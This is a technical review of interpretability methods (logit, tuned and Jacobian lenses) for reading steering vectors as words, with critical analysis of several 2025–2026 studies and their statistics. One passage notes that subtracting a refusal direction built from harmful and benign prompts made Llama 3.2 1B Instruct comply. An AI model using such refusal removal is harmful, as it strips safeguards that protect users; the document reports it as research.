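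The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{tuned}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible. To read a steering vector, a researcher uses $A_\ell v$ and drops $b_\ell$ because it cancels in a difference, as LayerNorm's constant does.

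A lens can predict a model's output well from features the model doesn't use. For example, if states that precede refusals share a feature that later layers ignore, the lens can learn to rely on that feature, and it will then respond to a vector that has no effect on the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) tested for this by intervening on the residual stream directions that most influenced the lens's prediction, then comparing the change in that prediction with the change in the model's output. Directions with a large influence on the lens generally had a large influence on the model too. This is the right kind of test for a lens's reading of a steering vector, since steering is also an intervention, but agreement on the directions that matter most to the lens doesn't guarantee agreement on a vector from another source.

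The tuned lens's correction may contribute little to the reading of a steering vector from an early layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compares the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and finds that the tuned lens's matrix is effectively the identity in the first third of the layers. Its advantage over the logit lens there comes from the constant $b_\ell$ alone, which is discarded when reading a steering vector. For those layers, the two lenses therefore give nearly the same list of words for a steering vector.

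### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a lens that measures effects instead of learning to predict outputs. For each layer they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The matrix inside the brackets gives, to first order, how a small change to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final state at position $t'$. The average runs over positions $t$, over $t$ itself and all the later positions $t'$ in the same text, and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each that resemble the model's training data. The lens then replaces all the later layers with this one matrix:

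$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ corresponds to one token and is called that token's J-lens vector. To read a steering vector, a researcher takes its dot product with every J-lens vector and sorts the tokens by the results, taking the same precautions about length and common shifts as before. Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens.

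Because the scores are averaged over later positions, the list shows what the vector disposes the model to write, now or later. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one context and hides effects that reverse between contexts. If a vector raises the logit of "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, "yes" scores zero. The list is therefore a fixed set of logit changes, much like a logit bias, except that it includes the part of the reprocessed effect that is the same in every context. If later layers always turn a vector into a higher logit for "Sorry", then "Sorry" would rank high on this list even if the vector's logit-lens list were gibberish.

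*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a partial remedy. The method sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with learned or fitted weights.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested the first-order prediction by steering with the J-lens vectors themselves. In 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, it added the vector for one word at a layer about halfway up and scored 1,500 candidate words. In 18 of the models, the steered word ranked first for 92–100% of the 300 words tested. Across all the other words, the actual and predicted shifts had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 after shuffling the words. Nonlinearity and context account for a good deal of the remaining variation. J-lens vectors are also the easiest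 case for the lens, because their definition selects them for a consistent average effect on a word, which a difference-of-means vector is not guaranteed to have.

### Separating the two effects inside the Jacobian

A vector's first-order effect on the final state at its own position is $(I + M)v$. Subtracting the identity from the Jacobian lens may therefore leave the reprocessed effect, depending on how the lens treats positions.

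The derivative contains an identity only when $t' = t$. In a text of $S$ tokens, $S$ of the $S(S+1)/2$ pairs with $t' \ge t$ have $t' = t$, so an average over all pairs contains the identity with a weight of only $2/(S+1)$, or about 0.016 for 128 tokens. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation on GitHub, confirms this numerically, with a last-layer matrix that is exactly $2/(S+1)$ times the identity. For 128 tokens, subtracting a full identity from such a matrix subtracts more than sixty times the direct effect it contains.

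Gurnee and colleagues' formula averages over later positions, but their pseudocode sums over them and averages only over $t$. If every pair counts equally in the average, the two resulting matrices differ by the constant factor $(S+1)/2$. This factor doesn't change a ranked list of words, but it does affect the subtraction.

| Version of the lens | Matrix at the last layer | What remains after subtracting that matrix |
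|---|---|---|
| Same position only | $I$ | Average response of later layers at the steered position |
| Sum over present and later positions | $I$ | That response plus the effects at all later positions |
| Average over all pairs | $\frac{2}{S+1}I$ | The same as for the sum, scaled down by $\frac{2}{S+1}$ |

Only the same-position version isolates the reprocessed effect at the position where the researcher adds the vector. Gurnee and colleagues tried such a variant and describe it as closer in spirit to the logit lens. Their default for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stops one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. A remainder computed from that default therefore omits the last layer's response.

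The summed version corresponds to a different and common use of steering, adding $v$ at every position. Averaging the accumulated effect over positions gives the same double sum as the pseudocode. To first order, $W_U J_\ell v$ therefore describes steering at every position, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* makes the same point about its own experiments.

For another purpose, Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's J-lens vector and its logit-lens vector, which is its row of $W_U$. Their results indicate how large the reprocessed part is, because the J-lens vector is, up to scale, the token's row plus a contribution from reprocessing. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The cosine rose to around 0.7 over the next fifth and approached 1 in the last few layers. A cosine near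 zero means that the reprocessing contribution is much longer than the row. At 0.7, the contribution and the row would be about equally long if they were perpendicular to each other. On this measure, most of an early addition's effect on a token's logit, on average and counting later positions, comes from the layers above it. However, the comparison is first-order, and in the early layers the J-lens vectors collapse into a small subspace that may not mean much.

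### Comparison with the logit lens

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. In one prompt, the model had to work out the planet Mars to reach the answer "red". The J-lens list contained "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave fragments such as "vah" in lower layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from the early layers and mostly skipped the intermediate steps, because it is trained to anticipate the output.

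*J-Space* gives an example using Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26.

Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens recovered more of those steps than either of the two other lenses. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets and substantial on the other four. On multi-step questions, removing the direction that the Jacobian lens assigned to an intermediate step disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. But the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as an advantage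 in a tool for finding intermediate steps.

The logit lens shows a steering vector's direct effect on the next token, without processing by later layers. The Jacobian lens shows an average of all the effects the vector may have, including those through later layers, over a horizon of up to 128 tokens in the default setup. If the two lists of words differ, the vector's typical total effect differs from its direct effect. If they agree, the average effect is close to the direct one, but the vector may still have other effects that depend on context.

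### Bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues number a model's layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 they find three bands of layers, which they label sensory, workspace and motor, after a neuroscientific theory of consciousness that inspired the study.

Up to about layer 38, the J-lens readings are mostly noise. They rarely include the model's next token, and the scores are not concentrated on particular words. From about layer 38 to 92, the readings contain recognisable concepts that persist from one position to the next, even when neither the prompt nor the reply mentions them. In one test, the model copied a sentence about a painting while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits, and "orange" topped the list at a range of layers. In the last few layers, the list switches to the next token, $J_\ell$ approaches the identity, and all three lenses converge.

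A steering vector at layer 95 that reads as "Sorry" therefore probably pushes the model to say "Sorry" as its next word. In the middle band, the same reading is less closely tied to the next word. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" at every token of the user's message. The model did not say "lightning" until the point in its reply where it named the thought. They did not steer the reply itself, so the effect had to reach it through attention.

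Word-like directions in the middle band also produce a stronger response in the next layer. When Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into that layer's MLP, the output was up to about ten times as large for J-lens vectors as for random directions. The test leaves out the rest of the state, so it is a rough guide to what happens in a real sentence. But it counts against the assumption that a vector with a clear word reading must act through its direct effect.

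The evidence for the boundary of the early band is weaker. Part of it is that the J-lens vectors of the early layers have similar geometry, but that similarity depends on how it is measured. The comparison uses the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, which omit the constants $\gamma$, and it weights every token equally. In a model whose constants vary widely, a direction can look large in the final state but barely change any logit. A direction that adds a little to the logits of a hundred thousand tokens that never come up can also count for more than one that decides between two plausible tokens. If the early layers share a few directions like these, they will resemble one another for that reason alone, and a measure that weights tokens by their probability might find no early block.

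Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of readable content in the early layers could be an artefact of the lens. In one test that doesn't use the lens, they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers the state moved smoothly with the mixture, but from about layer 38 it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This supports a real change near that depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it doesn't show that the layers below form a single block.

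### How much of a vector its words account for

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to run a test like the one Todd and colleagues ran on function vectors. They made a difference-of-means vector for each concept by recording the model's state just before it replied to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector by a weighted sum of 16 J-lens vectors, which amounts to a list of 16 words with positive weights. The median approximation accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

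They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, while they replaced the chosen item's vector with another item's. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the word part, 88% when they swapped pure J-lens vectors, and 5% when they swapped the other 93% or so of the vector, even though all the perturbations were the same size.

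A short list of words accounted for most of the effect when the task was to name a concept. The result for function vectors was nearly the opposite, probably in large part because the tasks differ. Naming a sport requires the model to output one of the words on the list. A function vector has to make the model apply a rule, such as giving the opposite, to a word in the prompt, so no fixed list of words contains the answer. Researchers would need to run the same split on vectors for refusal or tone to learn which pattern those follow.

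### Stated limits and reproductions

Each J-lens vector belongs to one token, so a concept without a one-token name appears in the list only as fragments. "Blackmail" appears as "black", which a reader has to recognise as part of the longer word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that all three lenses share this restriction to tokens. Gurnee and colleagues derived experimental vectors for longer words by averaging the model's states just before it would write each word. These handled "blackmail" correctly but had some of the tuned lens's tendency to jump ahead to the answer.

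The list also doesn't show how its entries, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues can't make sense of some readings in the middle band, and don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise. They chose the boundary between the middle and final bands after looking at the data and give no principled definition of it.

Other researchers have reproduced parts of the work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. It finds that ten prompts of 128 tokens are enough to make the lens preferable to the logit lens. Anthropic also published a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, including one by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda's commentary includes an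 independent replication of some findings on an open model. This may be the same replication as the one in the LessWrong post, so the two shouldn't be counted separately.

*JLence*, a small personal project, reimplemented the method from a description and tested it on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reproduced the three bands. In Gemma 2 9B, on a question whose answer was Paris, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of 42, while the logit lens did not do so until layer 31. In the smallest model, the logit lens did as well as the Jacobian lens or better in the middle layers.

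Gurnee and colleagues also found that removing the strongest J-lens directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 damaged multi-step reasoning far more than routine text prediction. This did not carry over to Gemma 2 9B in *JLence*'s test, where removing J-lens directions lowered reasoning scores by 35.6% and removing an equal number of random directions lowered them by 31.8%. Swapping the vector for "France" with the one for "China" also changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing. In a model of that size, a J-lens vector that reads as one country evidently affects others as well.

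*J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a failure to replicate on an even older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large production models and leave open how the structure they describe changes with model size. Most published steering experiments use open models with a few billion parameters, the size range in which evidence for the Jacobian lens is most mixed.

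## Do word readings predict what steering does?

Reading a steering vector's words takes one matrix multiplication, while testing the vector means generating text at many layers and strengths. If the reading predicted the result, researchers could discard weak vectors and pick a layer before steering anything. Two single-author preprints tested versions of this idea with the logit lens and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that the lens predicts success well. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found vectors that steer a model to correct answers even though the lens doesn't show those answers at any layer.

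### Vectors that push towards one answer

Billa uses prompts that have a one-token answer. At each layer, he applies the logit lens to the model's unsteered state and measures how often the correct answer is the top token in the whole vocabulary. He calls this fraction linear accuracy. It can be computed before any steering vector exists because it uses only unsteered states.

He then built 25 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and even or odd. Each answer has about 22 items, and each item appears in four sentence templates. For every family, he chose one answer as the target and built a difference-of-means vector from the prompts with that answer and those with the other. He then added the vector to the prompts with the other answer and measured success by how much the target's probability rose.

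In each of five models, 23 or 24 families gave usable results. Billa ranked them once by their highest linear accuracy at any layer and once by their largest rise in probability, and the two rankings were similar. The rank correlation ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.86 in Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 0.90 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.91 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, for example, the Europe/Asia family reached a linear accuracy of 41% and a rise of 0.20, while the ancient/modern family scored zero on both.

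Many families score near zero on both measures, which raises the correlation without testing the lens on anything difficult. Billa therefore repeated the calculation using only families with a linear accuracy above 10%. ρ stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the two larger models and the small Qwen, but fell to 0.52 in Gemma and 0.50 in Pythia. Those two figures come from twelve and nine families, too few to distinguish them from zero.

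The forecast also seems to need families that closely resemble one another. Billa tested it on another five families (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies) that differ in prompt format and number of possible answers, and found ρ = 0.18 (p = 0.54). Billa attributes this to the uneven design, and he may be right. But the concepts people want to steer in practice usually differ in the same ways, so the null result limits the forecast's usefulness.

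It is also unclear how much the lens tells us about steering beyond whether the model can answer the questions. Depending on the family, linear accuracy is 47% to 95% on prompts Gemma gets right and 0% to 17% on prompts it gets wrong. Linear accuracy in the small Qwen model predicts steering in Llama 3.1 8B with a ρ of 0.85, nearly as well as Llama's own linear accuracy does. That would be surprising if the measure mainly captured the geometry of one model's states, but it makes more sense if some questions are easier for every model. Comparing how well the lens and plain accuracy predict steering would settle this.

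### The choice of layer

Linear accuracy also helped predict which layer was best for steering within a family. Across Gemma's 26 layers, the correlation (ρ) between linear accuracy and the rise in probability ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 in the five mixed families. Both quantities increase with depth, so Billa controlled for layer number. The pooled correlation was then 0.51, and the correlation within each family remained significant except in geography.

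That control removes only a straight-line trend. Linear accuracy in Gemma is zero up to layer 15 and climbs steeply after layer 18, and steering also begins to work late, so some of the shared shape survives the correction. Always steering at the second-to-last layer would do almost as well as using the lens to choose a layer. In three of the five families, that layer has the highest linear accuracy, so the lens chooses it too. In the other two, steering there would achieve 92% (arithmetic) and 79% (geography) of the effect at the lens's chosen layer.

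Billa's third measure, perturbation sensitivity, predicted steering about as well. He adds a tiny random vector at a layer and records how far the logits move. Steering worked less well at layers where the logits moved more, and in three of the five families this correlation was stronger than the one with linear accuracy (ρ was −0.99 for arithmetic). Sensitivity falls with depth for most of the network, so the same objection applies. Still, the layers above an early injection evidently respond strongly to it but don't turn it into the target word.

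Adding a vector from London towards Paris at layer 22 made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The vector from layer 13, the middle of the network, changed nothing. Billa's explanation is that the middle layers hold the answer in a form that the unembedding can't decode. As evidence, he trained small neural networks to recover the answer from the states, and writes that their accuracy exceeded 70% at layer 15 for all five mixed families. But in his table the best accuracy at any layer is 65% for word changes and 63% for analogies, so the claim can hold for at most three families.

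### Billa's explanation, and where it fails

Billa explains the forecasts by a linear approximation. Let $C$ be the final normalisation followed by the unembedding, $h$ the state and $d$ the steering vector. Then

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d),$$

and the vector should work if $C(d)$ gives the target token a high score. In terms of the exact split, he sets the later layers' response $r$ to zero. This is reasonable for his best layers, which have only one to three layers above them. The target's score in $C(d)$ correlated with the rise in probability at 0.73 in Gemma, 0.78 in the small Qwen and 0.84 in Pythia.

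These correlations are lower than those for linear accuracy. If steering worked only through the vector's words, reading the vector should predict the effects of steering better than reading states that don't contain it. Billa suggests that linear accuracy captures how the whole concept is organised in the output space. A simpler possibility is that linear accuracy also reflects how well the model knows the answers.

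The two readings disagree for the even/odd family. Its linear accuracy was 27%, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. The target, "odd", ranks more than 13,000 places down the vector's word list, so the vector reading correctly predicts this weak effect, while the state reading does not. The vector's length may also matter, because Billa adds each difference at its natural length, and this one is only about an eighth as long as the Europe/Asia vector.

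Refusal doesn't fit the account so neatly. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Billa built a vector from 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts, and steering worked from the middle layer (layer 8 of 16) upwards. He credits this to separability, because the refusal direction separates the two groups of prompts there with a score of 0.988. Separability is a different measure from linear accuracy, and Billa also shows that separating the groups isn't enough for steering to work. For his factual families, trained classifiers separated target from non-target prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing.

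Billa didn't use the logit lens to read the refusal vector as words, so his result doesn't show whether the lens would have picked out the middle layer. His sample replies, in which the model complied after he subtracted the vector, come from layer 13. This case is a reason to be cautious about applying his late-layer rule beyond facts with one-word answers.

### Vectors that set a task

Nadaf computes function vectors as differences of means for 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, a country's capital or a noun's plural. Each vector is the model's average state at the last token of 15 prompts that begin with five worked examples, minus its average state on the same 15 inputs without examples. Adding the vector to a prompt without examples should make the model do the task as if it had seen examples. The study covers eight phrasings of every task and six models, the base and instruction-tuned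 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

Nadaf counts steering as a success when more than 10% of the answers are correct. The lens succeeds when the first token of the correct answer is among its top ten for more than 10% of prompts at some layer. Like Billa, Nadaf applies the lens to unsteered states. Nadaf expected that some answers would be readable but not steerable. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, three were readable but not steerable, and ten were steerable but not readable. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering at layer 4 produced the right answer 88% of the time with the best phrasing, while the lens never found more than 5.6% of the answers.

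The lens scores higher than steering in 12 of Nadaf's 72 cases, although the abstract claims that steering matches or beats the lens for every task on every model. Six of the 12 are on the task of reversing a sentence's sentiment, where Nadaf scores the lens on a choice between positive and negative, so guessing would get about half right. The other six are translation into Spanish, capitalising a word and spelling a word backwards, each on both versions of Mistral.

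Those figures also favour steering, because the column that supposedly holds averages over the eight phrasings holds the score of the best one. Nadaf's definition of success uses the average. Applying that definition to the averages given elsewhere in the paper changes the counts:

| | Both succeed | Lens only | Steering only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf's count | 58 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Count from the averages over phrasings | 53 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

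Three of the eight lens-only cases are sentiment reversal and mean little. One of Nadaf's ten cases should also be excluded, because steering the base Llama model to name a word's category succeeds only 8.5% of the time on average. Even without the three sentiment cases, the ratio is then nine to five instead of ten to three. Nadaf also reports the best result over all layers and strengths, which makes steering look even better.

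Three of the nine remaining cases use the task of giving a word's first letter, and these are doubtful. Steering counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in the next three tokens, which is a very easy test for a single letter. If the match ignores case, a model that just repeats "apple" passes. The largest gap in the paper, 96% for steering against 4.7% for the lens, comes from this task. The capital cities are much better evidence, since a model is unlikely to write the right city by accident.

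### Working vectors with unreadable words

Nadaf also applied the lens to the function vectors. Even for vectors that worked more than 90% of the time, the top 50 words were fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". Averaged over tasks, between 0.3% and 3.5% of these words matched a correct answer to any question in the task, depending on the model. The first-letter vector was a partial exception, since it promoted single characters in general but not the correct ones. This extends the result of Todd and colleagues, who found that a function vector's top words couldn't account for its effect.

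A poor lens could produce the same pattern, so Nadaf tried two stronger ones. The first was a tuned lens with a correction for each layer. It brought only one of 14 cases above the threshold (this check counts 14 steering-only cases, not ten). Nadaf's correction rescales and shifts each entry of the state separately. Because it can't mix entries, it can't turn a direction that the unembedding misses into one that it reads. This limit makes the failure less telling, not more telling as Nadaf argues, because a weak decoder can miss information that is present.

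The other check used a small two-layer neural network, trained to produce the answer from the state and tested on inputs it hadn't seen. Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers to measure how well one could score without using the input, and counted a case as passing if the real network beat it by at least five percentage points. Five of the ten cases passed. For capitals in the base Llama model, the real network put the right answer in its top ten 40% of the time using states from layer 2, compared with 12.5% for the one trained on shuffled answers.

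Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder tried. In three of them, the task is to name an object's colour. There are only about eight colours, so a network that always lists all of them does very well on a top-ten test, and the shuffled version scored at least as high as the real one. The test therefore couldn't have detected colour information in those states. The network also missed answers that the ordinary logit lens could read. In the base Gemma model it found none of the past tenses, while the logit lens found 67%, probably because the network had to produce words that never appeared as answers in its training data. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about what the states contain.

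### After steering

Nadaf next applied the lens to the steered states, and the results differed by model family. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the lens found 1% of object colours before steering and 92% after. In the base Llama model, steering also worked, but the lens then found at most 8% of capitals and 4% of first letters. Nadaf proposes that Mistral's vectors lead the model to write the answer into the stream in readable form, while those of Llama and Gemma redirect attention or MLPs without leaving a readable trace.

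The account of Llama has a problem. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output, so if the steered model is about to write "Paris", then "Paris" must be at the top of that layer's list. But lens accuracy is 8%, while steering accuracy is 67% (averaged over phrasings). This suggests that the two measures score different things, unless Nadaf left out the last layer or ran the lens at a strength where steering fails.

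Steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens looks for one particular first token. A model that writes a line break or "the city of" before "Paris" therefore passes the steering test but fails the lens test. A leading space can have the same effect, because many tokenizers treat "A" and " A" as different tokens. For the first-letter task, Nadaf looks for the bare "A", which may not be what the model writes. Tokenizers handle these spaces differently across model families, so some of the contrast between Mistral and the others may come from the scoring. The contrast also varies within Mistral, where the capitals stayed nearly unreadable after steering too.

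### Why the two studies seem to clash

In Nadaf's data, too, tasks with more readable answers tend to be easier to steer, so the studies agree on this point more than their titles suggest. Nadaf does not report a rank correlation between lens accuracy and steering accuracy, but one can be computed from the paper's tables. With sentiment reversal excluded and steering accuracy averaged over phrasings, ρ across the other eleven tasks is between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the model. Competence may again explain much of this, since Nadaf found correlations of 0.73 to 0.87 between a model's accuracy without any help and its accuracy under steering.

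Studies disagree about whether steering can work when the lens fails. Billa advises that a difference-of-means vector will have negligible effects if peak linear accuracy is below 5%. The base Llama model doesn't fit that rule on capitals. Steering works two times out of three, even though the lens ranks the right answer in its top ten for only 5.6% of prompts, so its top-one accuracy can be at most slightly above Billa's limit.

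Billa's and Nadaf's results probably differ mainly because they used different kinds of vector. Billa's vector for "Paris" is meant to produce "Paris" on every prompt, so adding a fixed amount to one logit is enough. Nadaf's vector for capitals has to produce "Paris" after France and "Tokyo" after Japan. A fixed change to the logits can't do both, so the effect must be reprocessed, with later layers combining the vector and the country in the prompt.

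This also explains the difference between reading states and reading vectors. Readings of the states predict steering in both studies, with the exceptions above. Readings of the vector predict it in Billa's study but hardly at all in Nadaf's, as we would expect if Billa's vectors act directly and Nadaf's don't.

The best layer for steering differs with the kind of vector. Billa's vectors work best at layers 22 to 24 of 26. Nadaf reports that function vectors work best at layers 2 to 8, but that range describes selected tasks. Averaged over all tasks, the best layer is about 11 of 32 in Llama, 13 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 42 in Gemma, or between a third and half of the way through the model. An answer typically becomes readable about 12 layers after the best layer for injection.

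Depth alone can't explain why the results conflict, because Billa and Nadaf each tried a range of layers and found that different parts of the network worked best. Billa's answer vectors did nothing in the middle layers, where Nadaf's task vectors did well. But Nadaf also tried strengths up to five times the vector's natural length, so Billa's vectors might have worked in the middle layers too at higher strength. Refusal steering shows that a vector meant to produce the same behavior on every prompt can work there.

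Differences in scoring make the gap look wider. Billa requires the correct token to rank first and measures steering by that token's probability. Nadaf counts the lens as correct if the token ranks in the top ten, and judges steering by a few tokens of text. A fair comparison would build both kinds of vector from the same prompts about capitals, add them to the same model at equal lengths, and score both on the next token. If the explanation above is right, the vector for "Paris" should promote "Paris" whatever the country, and the vector for capitals should promote each country's own capital even though its word reading lists no cities.

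### Choosing SAE features by what they do

Arad and colleagues tested word readings on SAE features, which researchers normally choose by looking at the texts that activate them. They scored each feature in two ways, both using its top 20 logit lens tokens. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.

The output score measures whether steering with the feature promotes the words on the list. Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and find the listed token with the best rank. If that token has rank $q$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, they compute

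$$P = \left(1 - \frac{q}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

Since the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, the bracket is close to one for any token with a non-negligible probability, so the score is roughly how much the best listed token's probability increased. The list comes from the direct effect, but the steered run also includes the later layers' responses. A high output score therefore means that the direct reading correctly predicts the total effect, at least on this one prompt.

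The scores depend strongly on layer depth. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. The layers in between score low on both, so the word list there describes neither what a feature responds to nor what it promotes. Few features score high on both measures.

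In one of their examples, from layer 8, the word list is accurate but gives a wrong prediction. The feature's top tokens are all versions of "primary", and the feature activates on that word. When the researchers steered with it at high strength, the model wrote "school school school", as though continuing from "primary". The lens correctly identified what the feature stands for, and the later layers then computed what usually follows it. This reprocessed effect looks like a failure of steering if success means writing "primary".

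Features with high scores on both measures sometimes behave similarly. One at layer 18 has "contact" as its top token, but steering with it filled the text with "lenses", a word further down the feature's token list. To check whether this was common, Arad and colleagues measured how often the generated words occur next to the feature's top token in ordinary text. The generated words occurred there much more often for features with high input scores, whatever their output scores.

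To test whether the output score finds useful features, Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 prompts and counted how many words from each feature's list appeared. Without selection, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 words per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while a random set of the same size didn't help. The gain also held within the later layers alone, so it doesn't come only from selecting late-layer features.

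However, both the output score and this measure of success count logit-lens tokens. A feature that made the text angrier without adding any of its 20 listed words would score zero on both. The test shows that features that promote their listed words on one prompt also do so on others, but not that they are the best features for changing anything else.

Arad and colleagues' results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, are more independent because an outside language model rates how well the text expresses a concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction. When they used the output score as a filter, SAE steering in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.55 at layer 20 and 0.47 at layer 31. AxBench had reported 0.19 and 0.14, and the claim of a two- to threefold improvement is based on this comparison.

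The improvement from the filter itself is smaller. When Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark without filtering, they got 0.29 at layer 20 and 0.39 at layer 31, so the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 and 1.2, respectively. They suggest that their baseline may have been higher because they sampled different instructions or because the rater was unstable. Each concept in the benchmark is paired with one feature, so rejecting a feature appears to remove its concept from the average. If so, the filtered score covers an easier set of concepts than the rival methods' scores. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

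Even so, the benchmark supports the idea that a feature's effects are a better guide to steering than what activates it. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found a related weakness in choosing features by their activations. They ranked SAE features by how differently they activate on texts with and without the wanted property, then replaced half of the top 100 with features drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. In Gemma 2 2B, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

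Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) draw a similar lesson about describing features in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. As Arad and colleagues summarise it, a description is better when it covers the feature's effect on the output as well as the texts that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to find that effect. One projects the feature onto the vocabulary, which gives only the direct effect. The other amplifies the feature in the running model and collects the tokens whose probability rises, so it also includes the later layers' responses. For the layer 8 feature, the projection gives "primary", and only the second method could bring up "school".

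## Injecting vectors at different depths

Billa's answer vectors worked best a few layers from the end of the network, and Nadaf's task vectors worked best between a third and half of the way through. This fits an assumption in many steering papers that a vector added late favours particular words, while one added earlier changes something more abstract. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) steers models to write training text in languages that have little of it. It adds vectors at about 21%, 48% and 74% of depth, based on the same assumption. It assigns grammar and language identity to the early layers, abstract concepts to the middle ones, and turning concepts into next-token probabilities to the late ones.

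At the last layer, the claim follows from the algebra because no layers come after the injection. It still needs testing at earlier layers. The claim also does not establish how much a word bias can achieve.

### One trained vector per layer

In a sweep with difference-of-means vectors, a poor result at one layer could mean that the layer responds badly to steering or that its activations yielded a bad vector. Sinii and colleagues avoid this problem by training a new vector for each layer, one per run, with reinforcement learning on maths problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers, numbered 0 to 27) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32 layers, numbered 0 to 31). Each result approximates the best that adding a fixed vector at that layer can do. They also trained a version with vectors at all layers at once, and a version in which all the weights could change.

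The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of maths problems. "Sampled" means drawing tokens from the model's own probabilities, as in training. "Greedy" means always taking the most likely token.

| | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at layer 0 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Vector at the best layer when sampling (16 in Qwen, 9 in Llama) | 40.1 | 41.8 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
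| Vector at the penultimate layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, the best single vector closed 87% of the gap to full fine-tuning in Qwen and 88% in Llama. The choice of layer mattered less than is commonly claimed. In Qwen, every vector from layer 0 to layer 22 scored between 35% and 40%, and in Llama, every vector below the last layer scored between 20% and 25%.

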